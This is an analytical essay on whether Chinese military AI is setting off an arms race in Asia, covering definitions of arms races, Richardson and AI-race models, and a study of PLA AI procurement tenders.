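# Chinese Military AI and the Question of an Arms Race in Asia

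## What the claim says and what would count as an arms race

Since 2017, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has made artificial intelligence (AI) one of the main aims of its modernization. Military AI, broadly defined, includes any military use of the technology, from software that plans supply runs to programs that identify ships in satellite images or suggest targets to a commander. It also includes autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The United States and most of China's larger neighbours are also working on such systems. Analysts disagree about whether these efforts amount to an arms race, and about how much of the military build-up in Asia is connected to Chinese AI.

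The South China Morning Post gave an early version of the warning in its 2019 article *Will China's embrace of military AI trigger a new arms race?*. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had called for an "intelligent military" at the 2017 Communist Party congress, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected China to narrow what was then a wide American lead. Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at the think tank RAND, thought that countries with resources, "most notably Japan", might adopt some version of "intelligent operations" to match the PLA, while others might buy more weapons to deter it. He meant operations in which AI helps forces to see, decide and strike. The PLA's own newspaper had described an example in which a swarm of drones, directed by a "brain" in the cloud, finds an enemy and attacks automatically. Bates Gill of Macquarie University in Australia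 expected China's potential adversaries to respond by developing stronger offensive and defensive capabilities.

Heath and Gill made slightly different forecasts. Heath described two reactions, and only the first, matching the PLA in kind, would be a race in military AI. A country that responds to Chinese drones by buying more submarines is arming, but not in AI. Gill said that the region's "offence-defence arms race" would "continue", which implies that it began before AI was involved. Neither gave a date or a rate of growth, so almost any later arms purchase by Japan could be taken as confirmation. Whether Heath was right about Japan depends on Tokyo's reasons for its purchases as well as on what it bought.

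### Two routes from Chinese AI to a neighbour's arsenal

*China's Military Employment of Artificial Intelligence and Its Security Implications* (Zhang, 2020) named two routes by which a Chinese programme could lead to a Japanese one. Zhang wrote the article for George Washington University's *International Affairs Review* while a master's student. It relies on reasoning and published sources and tests neither route, but it separates two causes that the newspaper forecasts had treated as one.

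The first route is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they arm too. Zhang's example is the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Suppose China watches the surrounding waters with AI-enabled early warning and keeps uncrewed craft nearby. China may see this as guarding its own territory. But Japan sees that China can now spot Japanese ships sooner and respond faster, with fewer lives at risk, and concludes that China has become more willing to escalate. Japan then buys sensors and drones of its own. Zhang adds that the reaction could spread beyond AI, to cyber operations and even nuclear proliferation.

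The second route is emulation, in which a state copies another state's weapons or methods because they seem to work, whether or not that other state is a threat. Zhang supposes that Chinese AI changes how the United States plans and positions its forces. Other adversaries of the United States would notice, and might put similar technology on their own missiles. North Korea, a treaty ally of China, could do this without fearing China.

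Zhang also places Japan on this second route, because AI in early warning could make it less dependent on American protection and better able to counter China. But a state that copies China in order to hold off China is on both routes at once. The distinction still matters in practice, because Chinese restraint might calm a government that is buying drones out of fear but would not stop one that buys them because they work. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, found considerable admiration in China for American leadership in AI and a focus on catching up with the United States, not overtaking it. China may therefore be copying the United States itself, and its neighbours may be following the same American example.

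The first route is based on the theory of the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, traced the dilemma to anarchy, which in political science means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them, so it can arise without malice. In a later essay, *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis pointed out that even a state certain of its neighbour's good intentions today has to allow for aggression later, and that it cannot credibly promise its own good behaviour either. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, explained that states with fundamentally compatible goals can therefore still end up in competition and at war, which Jervis had called the spiral model. The dilemma varies in severity, and Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and when each side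 expects the other to cooperate.

### How fast is a race?

An arms race is a way that states behave, unlike a security dilemma, which is a situation they face. Most scholars identify an arms race by its speed. The definition that recurs in the debate over AI comes from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied it to military AI. Wallace required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations", driven by the competition itself and not by domestic forces. He restricted the term to countries whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other and whose capabilities are "roughly comparable".

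Wallace also put figures on "abnormal". Military spending had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by 20 to 25. A budget that grows by 4.5 per cent a year doubles in about sixteen years, compared with a little over seven years at 10 per cent and about three at 25 per cent. Growth of 7 per cent falls between Wallace's two ranges, so it is unclear how to classify it. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but Scharre found that rapid growth above the normal level is a common criterion in the literature.

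The word "simultaneous" is hard to apply. To measure races, Wallace multiplied the two sides' growth rates, intending the product to be high only when both were arming fast. Paul Diehl re-examined the work in 1983 and objected that the measure could also pick up a one-sided build-up. For example, two rivals that both grow by 10 per cent score 100, but so does a pair in which one grows by 25 per cent and the other by an ordinary 4 per cent.

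Speed alone does not show that the rivals are reacting to each other. In an essay excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1987), Samuel Huntington wrote of races in which two states' preparations are "intimately and directly interrelated". Hostility and close attention do not prove such a link. An older essay republished by the US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021) grants that Washington and Moscow each saw the other as its principal adversary, studied the other's weapons programmes almost desperately and watched the balance carefully. Its author nonetheless denied that these facts made the relationship an arms race. That is a minority view, since most people treat the Cold War as the standard example of an arms race, but the logic holds for Asia. The fact that Japanese planners study the PLA closely does not show that they buy weapons because of it.

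Wallace's requirement that rivals have comparable capabilities creates a different problem, because applied strictly it would exclude most of the 2019 forecast before any military budgets were examined. China and the United States arguably meet it, as Scharre conceded in 2021, and the case has grown stronger since. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the United States still ahead but by the smallest margin since 2018. Taiwan and China are nowhere near comparable, and it is doubtful that Japan and China are.

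States can live in a security dilemma for decades without an arms race, because a worried government can sign an alliance, harden its air bases or accept the risk while its spending grows at the usual pace. An arms race can also occur with little security dilemma. James Lewis's short history of arms races for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) includes the 1930s, when German rearmament set off late build-ups in Britain and the United States. Hitler's Germany wanted conquest, so Britain was not misreading a defensive programme. Scharre concludes that competition in military AI is a security dilemma but does not meet the test for an arms race. He still considers it dangerous, chiefly because it could speed up combat and shorten testing.

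### Whether anyone can race for AI

Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) objects to the term "arms race" on the grounds that "AI is not a weapon". Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, developed the point in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes her argument that technological competition across whole economies, with warfare as one part of it, "is not really an arms race". She also thought the label was harmful because governments that believe they are in a race may adopt policies that escalate the rivalry.

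The argument starts from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy as well as in war, which Scharre compares to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Private firms do most of the investing, and most of what they build is not for military use. There is therefore no unit to count, as admirals counted battleships before 1914 and Cold War planners counted missiles. Lewis observes that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that selective use of them can support any account of who is ahead. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, add that it is unclear what winning would mean, because machine learning is a set of tools with uses as varied as recognising objects in images and composing symphonies. If rivals cannot tell who leads, they cannot match each other step for step as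 the naval powers did, and researchers cannot tell whether the pace is abnormal.

A recent restatement of the claim, NIPP (2026), concedes some of this. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that negotiators could count and cap is a category error, and that the real contest is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Chips and factories can be counted, at least roughly, but they are not arms, and a country may build a chip factory mainly for exports.

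Scharre's second argument is about money. In the estimate he used in 2021, AI took up less than 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He repeated the point in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, where he called the rivalry an "adoption competition" because both countries have roughly the same technology and are competing over whose armed forces learn to use it first. The small share is strong evidence against officials' claims that AI is their first priority. It is weaker evidence on whether there is an arms race, because Wallace's criterion is how fast spending grows, and Scharre gives only AI's share of the budget. If an item that makes up 0.7 per cent of a budget doubles in a year, it raises the whole budget by only 0.7 per cent, too little to show up in a test based on total spending. Measuring AI spending alone creates the opposite problem, since a new budget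 line that starts near zero can grow by more than 10 per cent in a year for reasons unrelated to rivalry. A fair baseline for AI has to come from elsewhere, such as how fast the same armed forces adopted earlier technologies, or how fast countries with no quarrel with China are adopting AI.

People who do speak of a race usually mean something narrower than AI as a whole. An open letter that researchers signed in 2015 warned that "a global arms race is virtually inevitable" if any major power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons. Haner and Garcia (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, treated the development of these weapons as a race and named the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as its top competitors. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* reported that PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, saw "clear signs" that such a race was starting. A drone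 that chooses its own target is plainly a weapon, and governments can order such drones by the thousand, as the United States set out to do with its Replicator programme. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites that programme, argues that when one country develops new military AI, others feel they must quickly match it.

This reply answers the objection that there is nothing to race for, but it does not establish that anyone is racing. Haner and Garcia's list shows who is ahead, not who is reacting to whom, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* asserts the pressure to match without measuring it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes the more careful, conditional claim that the pressure to out-produce a rival will grow if leaders come to believe that large numbers of cheap autonomous systems decide wars. Researchers can look for that belief in speeches and procurement plans.

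An uncrewed system, meaning a drone, vehicle, boat or submarine with no one aboard, may be remotely controlled and use no AI. Its autonomy depends on software, which photographs of the hardware do not reveal and an update can change overnight. Kania (2020) judged that nobody could assess with high confidence whether, when or how far the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. Outsiders can count uncrewed systems fairly well but autonomous weapons only poorly, and much of the argument about an AI arms race in Asia uses the number of uncrewed systems as a stand-in for the number of autonomous weapons.

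### The PLA's three stages

PLA writers divide the modernization of their force into three stages. Mechanization supplied tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization connects those machines through sensors, satellites and data networks, so that one unit can strike what another has found. Intelligentization, the PLA's word for building AI into weapons, command and support, is the third stage, and Zhang notes that China's 2019 defence white paper wrote it into official policy. The stages overlap. Zhang suggests that the PLA could turn retired J-7 and J-8 fighters into uncrewed aircraft by fitting them with AI navigation and combat systems, which would add third-stage technology to first-stage aircraft. Zhang also thinks that the PLA still needs better data links between its units, which is second-stage work. This overlap makes it harder to tell what China's neighbours are responding to. Chinese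 missiles and warships worried them well before 2017, and a government that arms against those weapons is not responding to Chinese AI.

### Four conditions

The 2019 forecast and the scholarly definitions together yield four conditions. A build-up in Asia must meet all four to count as an arms race that Chinese military AI set off.

1. The build-up is abnormally fast.
2. It responds to China.
3. It responds to Chinese AI in particular.
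4. China responds in turn.

Speed is on the list because armed forces always replace old equipment. A navy that swaps crewed minesweepers for robotic ones on its normal schedule is modernizing, even if it has a rival in mind.

The link to China has to be shown because a third cause can lead two states to arm in parallel. Suppose that Japan and China both watch the war in Ukraine, decide that cheap drones work, and order thousands. Their purchases would rise together as they would in a race, even though each would have bought just as many drones if the other had bought none. Domestic problems can also drive military programs. Japan has begun research on humanoid robots for guarding bases and moving supplies, which ChinaTechNews' *China Fears Resurgent Japanese Militarism as Tokyo Pursues Autonomous Combat Robots* (2026) attributes to a severe shortage of recruits.

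Even a military build-up that is clearly a response to China may have nothing to do with AI. The test is whether the neighbour would have bought the same things if the PLA had the same ships and missiles but no AI. If so, the region has a conventional build-up against a growing power, which is serious but is not what the 2019 warning was about. Even purchases prompted by Chinese AI may not be part of an arms race, since a neighbour may copy the technology without feeling threatened by it. Such copying spreads the technology, but it is part of a race only where rivalry drives it.

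The last condition separates a race from a one-sided reaction. If Japan arms against China while China arms against the United States, Japan's effort does not change China's plans, and there is no spiral between the two countries. The test is whether the PLA responds to Japan's AI plans by buying something it would not otherwise have bought. Complaints from Beijing are poor evidence of such a response, including the warning from Chinese critics in the ChinaTechNews report that Japan's plans could ignite a regional arms race.

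The list deliberately omits Wallace's rule about comparable capabilities. The forecast concerned neighbours weaker than China, and the rule would exclude an arms race between them and China by definition. Requiring a Chinese response can exclude many of the same cases, since a much stronger state may not react to a weaker one, but it leaves the answer to evidence.

No single kind of evidence can test all four conditions. Budgets are good evidence of speed but reveal very little about motives. Official documents give motives, but with a bias. Lewis remarks that declarations of an arms race are usually tools of political rhetoric, often used to get more money, and a ministry that wants drones has a strong incentive to mention China. Experiments can change only the Chinese AI in a scenario, which no historical record allows, but their participants are not governments spending real budgets.

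| Kind of evidence | Conditions it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models of arms racing | None directly; they work out when one side's arming should lead the other to arm | The results depend on the assumptions |
| Chinese tenders, military writings and weapons on display | Whether there is Chinese AI to respond to; sometimes whom China is answering | A plan or a parade does not prove use in the field |
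| Spending data and statistical tests | Abnormal speed; whether rivals' budgets move together | Budgets seldom separate AI from other items |
| National programmes in Japan and Taiwan | Response to China; response to Chinese AI | Official reasons may be sales talk |
| Comparison countries elsewhere in Asia | Whether AI spreads as fast where China is a lesser worry | No two countries differ in only one respect |
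| The record of American and Chinese moves | Whether China responds in turn | It may not carry over to China's neighbours |
| Survey experiments, war games and simulations | Whether AI itself changes how people respond | Choices in a game cost the players little |

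## What models of arms racing predict for military AI

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair of equations. Two hostile countries hold arms at levels x and y, which change over time, t:

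dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. Reaction, k, measures how strongly that country responds to its rival's arms. The burden of cost, a, which Richardson called fatigue, slows growth more as the country's own arsenal gets larger. Grievance, g, such as a quarrel over an island, adds a constant amount to growth regardless of what the rival owns. The letters l, b and h are the same three terms for the second country.

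Richardson tested the model on military spending before 1914, so x and y can stand for yearly budgets in billions of dollars. Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = 0.4, k = 0.3 and g = 10. When both budgets are at 100, the rival's arms add 30 a year to each budget, grievance adds 10 and the burden of cost subtracts 40, so neither budget changes. In general this resting point is g/(a − k), and the budgets move towards it from any starting point.

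If the countries ignored each other's arms, each would settle at g/a, or 25. The other 75 comes from their reactions to each other's spending. Each extra billion one side spends eventually leads the other to add k/a billion, or three-quarters of a billion. The first side then adds a little over half a billion in response, and so on in shrinking steps. If the ratio k/a reaches 1, the steps stop shrinking and there is no resting point. (When the two countries differ, the budgets settle only if ab is larger than kl.) Near that limit, small changes have large effects. If cheap drones lowered the burden of cost from 0.4 to 0.35, the resting point would double to 200.

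### Misjudging a rival's software

Each side may misjudge the other. A country that overestimates its rival's budget by 20 per cent reacts to 1.2 times the true figure, which has the same effect as raising k from 0.3 to 0.36. The table shows what happens if both sides make the same error, with both budgets starting at 100.

| Each side's estimate of the other | Effective k | Resting point | Growth in budgets at the start |
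|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent too low | 0.24 | 62.5 | −6 per cent a year |
| Accurate | 0.30 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 per cent too high | 0.36 | 250 | 6 per cent a year |
| 40 per cent too high | 0.42 | None | 12 per cent a year |

If both sides overestimate each other by 20 per cent, their budgets settle at two and a half times the level they otherwise would. If both overestimate by more than a third, the budgets never settle and keep growing. If only one side overestimates, its error has to reach about 78 per cent before the budgets grow without limit.

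Errors this large are more likely to persist about software than about ships. A foreign navy can count destroyers in satellite photographs of a shipyard, and it has years to correct a mistake before they go to sea. Such photographs don't show what software can do, and the PLA itself may not know how well its programs would work in a war. Foreign planners therefore have good reason to assume the worse case, since being caught unprepared would do more harm than wasting money.

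The argument holds even if planners are not pessimists. If pairs of rivals were as likely to underestimate each other by 20 per cent as to overestimate by 20 per cent, the average resting point would be about 156, well above the 100 that accurate estimates produce, because overestimates raise spending by more than underestimates lower it. But the argument does assume that governments react to software they cannot inspect. A Chinese improvement that nobody outside China notices will draw no reaction, and a ministry that doubts the PLA's announcements may discount them heavily. Secrecy therefore contributes to a race only where governments know that a programme exists but must guess how good it is.

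The example also shows that speed can be a misleading test for a race. In the runaway case, growth starts at 12 per cent a year, above Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent, but falls below 10 after about two years and then declines towards 2. Budgets that never level off can therefore grow at ordinary rates for decades. Conversely, if a crisis over an island, without any new weapon, raised g from 10 to 25 on both sides while estimates stayed accurate, budgets would at first grow by 15 per cent a year, fast enough to count as a race, but would eventually level off at 250.

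### What the equations leave out

Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The governments in his model do not plan ahead, bluff, or hold back in the hope that the rival will do the same. Only the burden of cost limits their spending, although economists who use the model often add national income. The symmetric example also leaves out differences in size. China can match an extra billion dollars of Japanese spending far more easily than Japan can match the same increase by China, so the two countries would need different values for reaction and cost.

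Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. With the values used above, two rivals settle at 100. If a third country of the same kind joins and each reacts to the combined arms of the other two, reaction rises to 0.6, which exceeds the burden of 0.4, so arms levels never settle. Something similar could happen among China, India and the United States if all three armed against one another, but India and the United States do not. An ally's weapons may also let a government spend less, which would make k negative for that ally, and the basic model does not allow for this.

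Richardson's model also implicitly assumes that each extra unit of arms is worth about as much as the last, or less. Smith cites an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that technologies with increasing returns break this assumption. An arms race may then have several levels at which it can settle, some high and some low, and arms control might move rivals from a high level to a low one. Increasing returns also give weaker countries more reason to choose a different technology. Software could have increasing returns because it is expensive to write but cheap to copy onto more drones. If so, a small neighbour might answer Chinese AI with sea mines or jamming equipment. Smith's historical example of such an asymmetric race is the one between the design of castles and the siege trains built to break them.

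### When arming helps and when it backfires

In Richardson's model, governments react to each other without asking whether reacting benefits them. Glaser (2004) began with that question in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*. A build-up is rational if it is the best way for a state to gain security and protect its other vital interests in its circumstances. Arming is then the right policy even if it starts a race or a war, because every alternative is worse. British rearmament against Hitler is a clear example. A build-up is self-defeating, or "suboptimal" in Glaser's term, if it suits the circumstances badly and the race that follows leaves the state less secure. Glaser argued that these are the races that make war unnecessarily likely.

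The circumstances include the state's power relative to its rival, whether attack or defence is easier, and what the state knows about the rival's motives. Americans discussing China disagree most about its motives. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguished a greedy state from an insecure one. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military advantages and showing resolve. Taking the same measures against an insecure state creates a security dilemma.

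A government that does not know whether China is greedy or insecure can still look for weapons that are useful in either case. Suppose a neighbour fears Chinese drones will overwhelm its air bases. It could buy interceptors and concrete shelters, or long-range drones that destroy Chinese launch sites before the Chinese drones take off. The shelters protect the bases whatever China's motives are. The long-range drones might protect them better against a greedy China, but they would give an insecure China a new reason to arm and strike first.

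Whether the safer purchase exists depends on two variables from Jervis's 1978 article: whether offence or defence has the advantage, and whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis measured the first partly by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the defender needs two dollars, each reply is larger than the last, but if fifty cents is enough, the replies shrink and the two sides settle down, as they do in Richardson's model when k/a is below 1.

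Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can drive an arms race even when they are wrong. Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well. European leaders believed then that offence had a large advantage, and they raised their military budgets sharply in response to one another. It became clear only after the war had begun that trenches and machine guns favoured defence.

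Cheap drones are easy to misread in the same way. In Ukraine they have made it very dangerous to move armoured vehicles across open ground, which suggests that they favour the defender. But an attacker can also send enough cheap drones to use up air-defence missiles that cost many times more. Jervis discussed a similar case from the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, after which some analysts concluded that missiles costing $20,000 had beaten tanks costing half a million and that defence was dominant again. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis could not reach a firm judgement.

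Range helps distinguish defensive drones from offensive ones. A small drone with a range of twenty kilometres can hit landing craft off a Taiwanese beach but cannot cross the Taiwan Strait. It is still not purely defensive, because an invading army could bring the same kind of drone ashore, much as Egypt used short-range air defences to cover its attack in 1973.

Sensors are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. A radar on a Japanese island seems to fit Jervis's category of purely defensive systems because it warns of an attack, but it also supplies targets once AI software sorts its data and passes it to missile batteries within seconds. Networks that track submarines are even harder to regard as purely defensive, because a country whose missile submarines are easy to find may lose its ability to retaliate.

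Decision support systems, the programs that suggest assessments, targets or plans to a commander, have no range or outward shape. A program that helps a general staff to repel a landing can probably help it to plan one. Military AI therefore clearly does badly on distinguishability. On the other variable, it remains open whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer probably differs between the Taiwan Strait and the Himalayas. Jervis thought that most of history came closest to a world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. States in such a world face a security dilemma, but they can usually manage it.

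*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that a shift towards offence does not always make states worse off. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a modest arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. As the advantage moves towards offence, their welfare first falls and then recovers somewhat, although war is likely at the offensive end of the range. If the result holds, knowing that drones favour the attacker a little more than before is not enough to tell whether they make both states worse off.

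### Races for an uncertain prize

Richardson's model and Jervis's variables apply to rivals that build up weapons. Other models treat AI as a race to a breakthrough, in which haste raises the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of this kind.

In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling, µ. The team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 1, a team considers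 a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues found that enmity between teams (e) makes disaster more likely, and that adding teams usually does too. Wide variation in capability (a high µ) makes it less likely, because a team then gains little by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, more information about capability can also raise the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. The risk is lower when teams know only their own capability, because the teams that cut corners are then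 the weak ones, which seldom win.

The ranking of the three information levels depends on enmity. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, where capability counts for little, the risk is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know both. The risk is still lowest, at 50 per cent, if they know neither, but a defence ministry cannot choose to be ignorant of its own programme.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the approach to states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology. The slightest lead guarantees victory in the earlier model, but in theirs a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. With their logistic formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

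They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state gains more by neglecting safety. They partly disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. Learning about each other's progress can show two states that they are close, which leads them to cut corners, or that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less. The first effect dominates if a tiny lead settles the race, so information raises the risk, as Armstrong and colleagues warned. Openness lowers the risk when luck and other factors matter more, because the second effect then dominates.

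For most military AI in Asia, the less decisive version looks more realistic. Better image recognition or route planning helps an armed force, but a rival with slightly worse software has not lost. On that assumption, China and the United States would run less risk if each knew more accurately how far the other had progressed. A small country that knows it is far behind China would also have little reason to rush. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a trailing state leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. If the trailing state is capable, its restraint depends on hostility staying moderate.

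### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work focuses less on who wins the race than on whether anyone can stop racing. Many people who think a race is unavoidable have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this reasoning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the gains and overlook that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. If the added danger is large enough, racing is no longer in a state's own interest.

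*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a similar idea in a model of countries pursuing superintelligence. A government can pause completely, or race and accept a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The players may be unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Under some conditions, self-interest alone could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. A large winner's advantage weakens the case for pausing because the loser would be subordinate to the winner.

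*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, is the fullest recent treatment. It models two competing firms but suggests that the players could also be the United States and China. Each firm advances its technology until it chooses to stop for good. The further the leading firm advances, the greater the chance per year of a disaster that ends all profits for both. A firm continues as long as the next step would raise its future profits by a larger proportion than the risk it adds. For example, it continues if another year of work would add 8 per cent to profits and carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster.

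If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. But if the delay is long enough, racing forever can become self-enforcing, since a firm that stops falls behind for a long time before its rival finds out and follows.

Trust between rivals also affects whether they race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In the version they analyse, both firms would stop at once if each could count on the other to do the same. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With a moderate amount, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and faster detection may at first make matters worse. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and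 if both firms wait, the race continues. Even faster detection restores the good outcome.

Fudenberg and Koh are concerned with knowing whether a rival has stopped, whereas the earlier disagreement over information was about knowing how capable the rival is. A state could be quite wrong about the quality of Chinese software and still respond to a visible halt in Chinese tests. But a halt in software development is hard to see, which is one reason agreements on military AI are hard to verify.

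An experiment supports the idea that rivalry itself affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate pay but increased the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind helped to explain unsafe development. Personal taste for risk could not explain it alone.

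The experiment is in one way closer to military AI than the models are, because the player who took the risk bore the danger. A navy that fields an unreliable drone swarm mainly endangers its own operation, and perhaps a nearby ship, rather than every country. The models of a shared catastrophe fit superintelligence, or an accident that starts a nuclear war, much better than they fit the drones and targeting software that China's neighbours are buying now.

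### Why the values must come from data

None of these models shows that an arms race is under way in Asia. They give conditions for one, and the values of k, a and g have to come from evidence. Even good spending data may not supply them. In the symmetric example, two countries with k = 0.3 and a = 0.4 settle at 100. Two countries that ignore each other, with k = 0 and a = 0.1, also settle at 100 if g is 10. If all four countries start with the same budget, the two pairs follow the same path, because it depends only on the difference between a and k. A researcher who saw only the budgets could not tell a race from two governments spending for reasons of their own.

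The same problem occurs outside the example. Smith points out that steady exponential growth, which Richardson took as support for his model, could equally come from each country's own arms industry or from both countries reacting to a third. Statistical studies have found only limited evidence of the stable reactions Richardson described, and their results depend on the measure of spending and the other variables included. The model is also flexible enough that a determined researcher can keep adjusting it until it fits.

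A single k combines a neighbour's reactions to everything it sees in the PLA, from destroyers to algorithms. To test the 2019 warning, researchers would have to split k into two coefficients, one for the reaction to Chinese ships and missiles and one for the reaction to Chinese AI, and show that the second is above zero. The useful cases are those in which Chinese AI advanced suddenly while the rest of the PLA did not, or in which a neighbour changed its plans after learning something new about Chinese software.

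## How fast Chinese military AI is advancing: tenders, writings and displayed weapons

Chinese military AI can set off an arms race only if it exists, or if China's neighbours at least believe it does. Outsiders cannot inspect the PLA's software, so they judge its progress from what the PLA asks firms to build, what Chinese experts write for one another, and what the armed forces display.

### What the PLA asks firms to build

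The PLA publishes many of its smaller purchases as tenders (public requests for bids), partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected these documents, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers identified these requests with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset by hand. They reported on command, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting, but left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, so their findings are much more informative about military AI in general than about autonomous weapons.

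Many of the PLA's requests were for decision support systems. It wanted software to search news, social media and business data for signs of unrest, political tension or natural disaster, and software to help commanders plan a response. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many armed forces want such tools, but PLA leaders also distrust their officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues think they hope machine advice will make up for its shortcomings.

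American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, engaging it, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests were for the first three steps, and a few were for damage assessment. Software that does these jobs well makes existing missiles more dangerous, even if it doesn't choose the targets.

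The PLA asked for software to combine readings from many sensors and track surface ships. It also wanted help recognising submarines from sonar, improving torpedo homing and building three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Other requests were for groundwork such as mapping ocean noise, salinity and temperature layers, which a detection program needs to tell a submarine from the ordinary sea. Probasco and colleagues connect this effort to American submarines, which are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. Software that finds American submarines would presumably find Japanese ones too.

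The evidence on space is weaker. The PLA requested algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, and tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. But many of the space requests were short. In some, "algorithm" may mean ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor has to detect, not just one to attack. Probasco and colleagues included the doubtful cases.

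The requests for deepfakes, synthetic video or audio that passes for real, were more explicit. One described a library of samples, gathered from public material in at least ten languages, that would let operators replace people's faces and heads in videos and generate new scenes with sound. The PLA also wanted tools to detect deepfakes and portable systems for use in Tibet, so not all of this is for foreign audiences. One cyber request does point towards Japan. It concerned tests of encryption methods, and one it named was probably MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read encrypted messages it collected years ago.

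Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. That is enough time to adapt commercial software and see whether it helps, but hardly enough to develop a major system and test it for war. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as wide experimentation in which the PLA expects many projects to fail. This speed can still matter, because an organisation that tries many things cheaply finds out sooner which ones work. However, many tenders require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the newest firms.

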